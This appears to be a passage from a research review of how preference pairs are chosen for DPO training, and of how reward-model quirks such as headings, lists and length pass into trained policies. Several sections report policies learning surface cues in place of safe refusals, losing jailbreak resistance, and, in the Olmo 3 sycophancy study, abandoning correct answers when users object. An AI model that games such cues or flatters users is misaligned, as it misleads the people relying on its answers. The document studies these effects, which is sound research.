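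The experiment also doesn't directly test best-versus-worst pairing, because it selected only the chosen response and kept UltraFeedback's rejected one. Most of the new chosen responses probably came from the policy, while the rejected ones came from other models, so DPO could also have learned the difference between the models' styles.

### When a response's source gives away its label

Differences between models can matter more than the selection rule. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts, then tested each policy with 100 harmful requests. The figures below are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results. The first measure is the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the worst of five harmfulness ratings,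 and the second is the share that lacked typical refusal phrases.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Rated most harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the policy's own responses | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response over the policy's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's response over the policy's own | 55% | 85% |
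| The dataset's human-chosen response over the policy's own | 57% | 86% |

Best-versus-worst pairing produced the safest policies by GPT-4o's ratings, so selecting extremes did not ruin safety training here. The worst results came from pairs in which one source supplied every chosen response and the policy supplied every rejected one. When GPT-4o supplied every chosen response, a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policies learned surface cues instead of safe behavior.

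This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not identify the cue. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses changed the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing list symbols and stray markers raised it to 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. No reward model checked which response was safer in the worst pairs, so incorrect labels may also have contributed. The advantage of using only the policy's own responses is also less certain, because the pool of 11 models did better on refusal phrases.

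Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine the same problem in pairs that always favor the larger of two models. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. A classifier that sees only this feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

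The difference $p_c - p_r$ is the attribute imbalance. If the same two models write every pair, collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it.

In one set of mathematics responses, Curci and colleagues could perfectly separate chosen from rejected responses using features other than length, such as bold text and hash marks. Such pairs also trained policies poorly. Data from many models, labeled by a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1. Using nine models to write the responses, still without a judge, helped three of the four policies tested. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

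*More is Less* favors responses from a single model, whereas these results favor responses from many. The two findings are compatible if what matters is how well the model that wrote a response predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. It predicts nothing when one model writes every response, and when many models write both chosen and rejected responses, it predicts less than when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

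A scorer's quirk can create the same shortcut even when all the responses come from one policy. In the earlier example with headings, a classifier using only headings would correctly classify 63% of random pairs, 80% of pairs made from the best and worst of five, and almost 100% of pairs made from the best and worst of 64. Wang and colleagues' single-policy responses were much harder to separate, so their scorer's quirks apparently did not dominate the pairs.

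Neither paper counted style features in the trained policies' responses. Huang and Goyal did look at style in policies trained on pairs where Gemma's response was always chosen over Mistral's, and found that the policy picked up the extra emojis in the chosen responses.

### The missing experiment

Apparently nobody in 2025 or 2026 varied the pairing rule while keeping the scorer and the number of pairs the same, and measured length, formatting or flattery in the trained policies. Tsai and colleagues measured length at different minimum gaps, but the number of pairs also differed greatly between them.

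*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) came close to testing whether policies pick up the scorer's quirks. It compared random pairs with pairs that had the largest implicit reward gaps, chosen from the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, using the same labeling budget for both methods and policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The selected pairs gave no consistent advantage in win rate. With a weak scorer, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with that scorer, accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs but only 0.4 with selected pairs. Random pairing is therefore not always the safer choice, although the average for random pairs reflects a few runs that collapsed. The experiment can't settle the question about quirks, because it selected pairs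 by the policy's reward gap instead of the scorer's and did not count style features.

A controlled experiment could work as follows:

1. Train two reward models on the same data, plus a few hundred planted pairs. In one, the planted pairs favor responses with lists. In the other, the same pairs have the opposite labels. Check that the two models still agree about quality.
2. Sample 20 responses per prompt from a policy that uses lists in a quarter to a half of its responses, and score them with both reward models.
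3. Make three datasets with each scorer, with one pair per prompt in each: a random pair, the best and worst of the 20, and a moderate-gap pair whose scores are nearest to one standard deviation above and below the mean.
4. Train three policies on each of the six datasets with identical DPO settings, and save each policy at several points during training.
5. Count lists, bold text, links, emojis and words in responses to new prompts. Measure quality with checkable answers and with a judge from an unrelated model family, after testing that judge for format preferences.

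One policy can be trained on pairs from a scorer that rewards lists, and another on pairs from a scorer that penalizes them. Subtracting the second policy's list rate from the first's cancels any increase from other causes that both policies share, such as the one Zhang and colleagues saw with their baseline scorer.

Counting several features is worthwhile because, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on correlated features, and correcting for one can shift the pressure to others. The retrained scorer in the first table may be an example, since its preference for bold text fell while its preference for lists rose. Testing for flattery would require a separate pair of scorers with opposite preferences for agreement, and prompts in which the user makes a mistake. Shapira and colleagues show that only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response can change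 the learned reward for agreeing relative to correcting, so the experimenters should also count these pairs in each dataset.

If half the responses have lists and lists have a correlation of 0.2 with the score, the normal model predicts an imbalance of about 11% for random pairs, 21% for moderate-gap pairs and 37% for best-versus-worst pairs. The other scorer should give the same figures with the opposite sign. If the policies' list use changed in proportion to these imbalances, the difference between policies trained on the two scorers' pairs would be over three times as large with best-versus-worst pairing as with random pairing.

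Best-versus-worst pairs may also improve quality faster, so the policies should be compared at equal quality as well as after equal training. If these pairs still produce a larger difference in list use at equal quality, they amplify the quirk relative to the useful things the policy learns. If the difference disappears, they just train the policy faster.

The results could depend on the type of scorer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the choice of which responses to compare affects what DPO learns, even with unlimited data, unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A pairwise scorer such as PairRM can have preferences that don't follow that model, so the experiment would be worth repeating with one.

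An easier first step, which needs no new training, would be to count bold text and links in the answers of the 84 policies that Xiao and colleagues trained. ArmoRM usually favors bold text and disfavors links, so the counts would show whether their frequencies move in opposite directions as the pairs become more extreme.

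## Pairing rules meant to keep the scorer's quirks out

A developer who can't remove a scorer's quirks can still try to choose pairs that reflect fewer of them. Some rules select pairs that differ little except in quality. Others control length, add a second scorer, or do without a scorer. The evidence on all these rules comes mostly from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Score gap relative to distance

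Huang and Goyal argue that a policy can learn from any difference between the two responses, so a good pair has a wide score gap and few other differences. They call their metric the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(\Delta s) - \tfrac12}{d_{\text{edit}} + d_{\text{prob}} + 1}.$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the score gap, $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and $d_{\text{prob}}$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The rule computes DCRM for every pair of responses sampled for a prompt and keeps the pair with the highest value.

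The table applies it to the egg example, with invented distances. Response F, a new one, copies B, the short correct answer, but adds a bold heading. The scorer gives F an undeserved extra point for the heading.

| Pair | Score gap | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over E (long guide over broken-off answer) | 5.5 | 200 | 100 | 1.6 |
| B over E (short right answer over broken-off answer) | 4.5 | 33 | 20 | 9.1 |
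| B over D (short right answer over short wrong one) | 3.0 | 25 | 5 | 14.6 |
| F over B (heading over no heading) | 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 33.0 |

Without F, the rule picks B over D, which differ mainly in the cooking time. This is a better training pair than A over E, the best-versus-worst pair. With F in the sample, the rule picks a pair that teaches only the quirk. The numerator comes from the same scorer, so an undeserved point counts as much as a deserved one, and a pair that differs only by a quirk requiring few edits gets the highest value. Such near-copies are also the pairs most prone to likelihood displacement.

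The metric also behaves differently with different scorers. In the example, the logistic function has nearly levelled off, so gaps of 4.5 and 5.5 count almost equally. ArmoRM, the scorer in the experiments, gave average gaps of only 0.03 to 0.04 points between the best and worst of five responses from the policy. At that scale, the numerator is proportional to the gap.

Huang and Goyal trained three chat models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, with five responses per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

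| Policy | Source of responses | Best-versus-worst | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | The policy | 22.36% | 22.41% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.49% | 17.42% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | The policy | 22.80% | 24.77% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.43% | 21.73% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | The policy | 27.03% | 28.08% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Mistral-7B | 22.96% | 26.71% |

Each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so most of these differences would be weak evidence on their own, but all six are in the same direction, as are those in three further comparisons where the two responses had to come from different models. The rule changes best-versus-worst pairing only mildly. When the policy wrote the responses, the selected pairs kept 85% to 90% of the widest possible gap, while their edit distance fell by 13% to 18%.

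Across datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. The two distances correlated almost as strongly as the full metric, at −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Part of this may reflect where the responses came from, since two responses from one model are usually closer than responses from two models. DCRM's correlation was weaker on other benchmarks, at 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

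An ablation on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which removed one part of the metric at a time, shows that the score gap matters most. Without it, the rule picks the two most similar responses, and the win rate fell to 14.81%, not far above the 12.57% before training. Neither the log-probability difference nor the edit distance was clearly necessary. Removing the log-probability difference gave a win rate of 22.10%. Removing edit distance gave 24.04%, the highest of all, although the Arena-Hard score fell from 16.07% to 14.61%.

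### What the pairs contained and what the policies learned

Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. It picked mainly from 11 relevant features, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as tone and humour. A difference counted as desired if it was in a relevant feature and the chosen response was better on that feature.

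In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's best-versus-worst pairs, 64% of the named differences were relevant, but only 42% were desired. In the 22% that were relevant but not desired, the chosen response was worse or neither response was clearly better. The figures for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct were almost the same.

They then compared each policy's answers before and after training. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, only 30% of the differences were desired. The more common a difference was in the training pairs, the more often it appeared between the old and new answers, for both relevant and irrelevant features. One would expect this if early training follows the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

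Selecting by DCRM barely changed the share of desired differences, which went from 41.8% to 41.5% for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and from 43.3% to 44.8% for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a sampling error of about 2 points. These changes are too small to confidently credit the higher win rates to cleaner pairs. The relevant features also came from ArmoRM's own criteria, so a difference that reflects a quirk in how ArmoRM judges helpfulness could be counted as desired.

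Response length gives a more direct test. LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct's average response length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,980 to 2,725 with best-versus-worst pairs and to 2,825 with DCRM pairs, even though DCRM should discourage a preference for long answers, since two responses are at least as many edits apart as their difference in length.

These runs come closest to the missing experiment because only the pairing rule changed and the researchers recorded a style feature, response length. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the average length rose from 1,502 to 1,530 with best-versus-worst pairs and to 1,529 with the most similar pairs. Selecting extremes therefore added almost no more length than selecting similar responses, although it produced a far better policy. This result covers only one policy and one scorer, ArmoRM, which may not favour length much among this model's responses.

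### Rules for length

One length-aware rule treats all responses near the top score as equally good and chooses the shortest. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use it in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where one model writes responses, grades them and judges its own grading. In the egg example, if "near" means within 1 point of the top score, the rule chooses the short answer B instead of the long guide A. If it means within 2 points, the rule chooses the six-word answer C.

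Under the normal model, this rule can easily overcorrect. If length has a correlation of 0.2 with the score, pairing the best and worst of five responses makes the chosen one longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.47 standard deviations of length. If the developer chooses the shorter of the two top-scoring responses, the chosen one is on average 0.16 standard deviations shorter than the rejected one, and the average score gap falls from 2.3 to about 2.0 standard deviations. A narrower band would balance the lengths better, but the right width depends on the scorer's scale and how strongly the scorer favours length.

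Matching lengths, as in LLM-jp-4, avoids this overcorrection. In the egg example, that model's limit on length differences would leave B over E as the pair with the widest score gap. The policy could then learn from a complete answer and one of similar length that breaks off.

However, equal lengths don't remove other shortcuts. In Curci and colleagues' larger-over-smaller pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time with Qwen3 models, but only 44% to 48% of the time with OLMo 2 models. In one of the OLMo 2 datasets, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected responses well, with an AUROC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

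The two OLMo 2 datasets raised benchmark scores by an average of 0.5 and 1.0 points across four policies, compared with at most 0.1 for the two Qwen3 datasets. Data from many models, labelled by a judge, raised them by 2.5 points. Balancing lengths may have helped a little, but most of the gap with the judge-labelled data remained.

### A second scorer

A developer can select each pair with one scorer and use another to label which response is "chosen", hoping that the second scorer won't share the first one's quirks. But the first scorer's quirks still influence which contrasts are available, because it was used to pick the two responses.

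The table gives results from the normal model for the best and worst of five responses, with equal variances for quality and for each scorer's error. The quirk has a correlation of 0.2 with the score and is unrelated to quality. Each entry is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, in standard deviations.

| Rule | Quality | Quirk of the first scorer only | Quirk that both scorers share |
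|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer selects and labels | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| First selects, second labels | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| First selects and labels, second removes pairs it would reverse | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Select and label by the average score | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Relabelling halves the first scorer's private quirk but lowers quality somewhat and brings in the second scorer's quirks. Removing disputed pairs improves quality but leaves almost all of the quirk, because most of the pairs that favour it are already in the right order. Averaging the scores looks better than either, since it improves quality and nearly halves the quirk. None of these rules reduces a shared quirk much, and two make it worse. Reward models often share quirks, especially when they start from the same base model.

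The nearest experimental evidence comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with pairs in which every chosen response came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected response from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, then had GPT-4o relabel them. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the originals. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels had about the same average benchmark score as the one trained on the original labels (62.9 against 63.4), but its responses were about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's bias towards long responses. If they are right, changing about a fifth of the labels was enough to pass that bias on to the policy.

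### Fitting the size of the gap

Plain DPO uses only the order of the scores, which can turn a tiny quirk into a strong preference. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They train the policy so that $\beta$ times the implicit reward gap matches the reward model's score gap, by minimising

$$\big(\Delta s - \beta\,(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l))\big)^2.$$

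The exact solution is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$ for any set of pairs that connects all the responses. So the pairing rule no longer determines the target, though it still affects what the model learns in a short training run.

The scorer described earlier adds a hundredth of a point for headings. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target multiplies the odds of a heading by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. If half of the right answers had headings before training, 52.5% would have them afterwards. In the best-versus-worst target for plain DPO, the same quirk counted more than half as much as being right.

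However, distillation still passes on large quirks in the reward model. An undeserved full point would multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train against a family of reward models, aiming for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. They report that this makes the policy more robust to shifts in the distribution of preference labels. This protection requires at least one of the reward models to be roughly right, so it fails for a quirk that all the models share.

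Another method uses no numerical scores. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), an annotator judges which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Training then pushes the implicit reward gap for that pair above the gap for the other.

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Chittepu and colleagues derived these comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores. When every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one, the policy ordered test pairs correctly about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest baseline. It gained accuracy on narrow-gap pairs but lost it on wide-gap ones. With random comparisons, accuracy was lower, but the policy's implicit gaps followed the original score gaps more closely.

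The method avoids badly calibrated rating scales, but an annotator who overvalues headings will also judge a preference for headings to be strong. The weaker pair's gap only sets a minimum for the stronger pair's gap, so the stronger pair's gap can grow too wide.

### Pairs without a scorer

The simplest way to avoid a scorer's quirks is to build pairs without a scorer. Geng and colleagues took the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model of the same family. They used Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been instruction-tuned but not preference-tuned, and its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which uses much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised the average to 63.0.

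Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the quality difference grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made the policy worse.

The formula for separate samples applies directly to such pairs. The target is $\log(p_c/p_r)$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are now the probabilities that the stronger and weaker models give to a response. This target includes every habit that distinguishes the two models, whether or not the habit is related to quality.

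In one of Geng and colleagues' controlled experiments, a small difference that always favored the chosen response had a large effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote an average of 81. Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses with three headings instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

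Preference pairs can also transfer less visible traits, such as sycophancy. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes 125,000 pairs that prefer a Qwen3-32B response to a Qwen3-0.6B response. It also includes about as many pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from the responses of 23 models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Training on only the Qwen pairs gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Training on only the GPT-4.1 pairs produced less than half of the increase seen with the full recipe.

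Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy apparently learned this from text that rarely showed it. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so counting agreement in the pairs would have suggested that they discouraged sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible, but this did not reduce the effect. Across 15 pairings of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies. These results weaken the case for relying on attribute imbalance alone, at least when different models write the two responses.

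Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training, followed a similar pattern. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score on three jailbreak-resistance tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen 2.5 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one. Training on the official Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the training prompts probably explain much of the drop.

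### Why strong-over-weak pairs helped some policies and not others

Huang and Goyal also trained policies on pairs that always favoured the stronger of two models, and got much worse results. Their main table lists 10.31% for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, but a fuller table lists that figure under a different pairing and 17.79% for this one.

| Work | Chosen over rejected | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
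| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 to 63.4 on 11 benchmarks |
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 50.0 to 55.0 on 11 benchmarks |
| Geng and colleagues | The policy over Llama 3.2 3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 to 64.3 on eight benchmarks |
| Huang and Goyal | Gemma-2-9B over Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 12.57% to 13.26% length-controlled win rate |
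| Huang and Goyal | Gemma-2-9B over Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.15% to 10.31% or 17.79% length-controlled win rate |
| Curci and colleagues | Average of five same-family pairings | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 38.8 to 38.6 on four benchmarks |

The choice of benchmark can't explain the contrast. Tülu-3-8B-SFT also gained 24 points on AlpacaEval 2, the kind of test on which Huang and Goyal's policies did poorly, and it improved on all four benchmarks in the last row.

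The success of a fixed pairing rule probably depends on how reliably the stronger model writes the better response. GPT-4o preferred the larger Qwen model's response in 80.5% of pairs, while ArmoRM preferred Gemma's to Mistral's in only about 70%. When Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM to label the same Gemma and Mistral responses, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's win rate rose from 13.26% to 14.13%, and the share of desired differences in its new answers rose much more, from 19% to 29%. The scorer, despite its quirks, did better than the fixed rule here. ArmoRM's labels may have corrected mistakes, but they also made a response's source a weaker clue to its label.

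Gemma and Mistral come from different families, and using two models from one family should reduce irrelevant differences in style. But Curci and colleagues used same-family pairs, including some with very large differences in size, and still found little benefit, so a shared family and a wide difference in quality are not enough.

The policy's earlier training may also partly explain the results. The models with large gains had no previous preference tuning, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been preference-tuned and gained only 0.4 points. OLMo-2-1B-SFT is an exception because it had no preference tuning either but did not improve. It is much smaller than the two models with large gains.

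The direction of the easiest shortcut may also matter. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A policy that learned this shortcut would ramble less, which would do little harm. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the length limit, and the chosen response was usually the longer one in their Qwen3 and Gemma pairs. Huang and Goyal's pairs taught the policy to use emojis.

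Training settings probably contributed as well. Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two fixed models needed unusually low learning rates, and that higher rates sometimes made a policy worse than it was before training. Huang and Goyal used a single learning rate, five times the one that often worked best for such pairs, although the two groups used different loss functions. Curci and colleagues' policies still did poorly after careful tuning, so training settings can't be the whole explanation.

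To find out whether the pairs or the policies caused the difference, one could train Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the Gemma-over-Mistral pairs and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the Qwen 2.5 pairs, tuning the learning rate separately for each.
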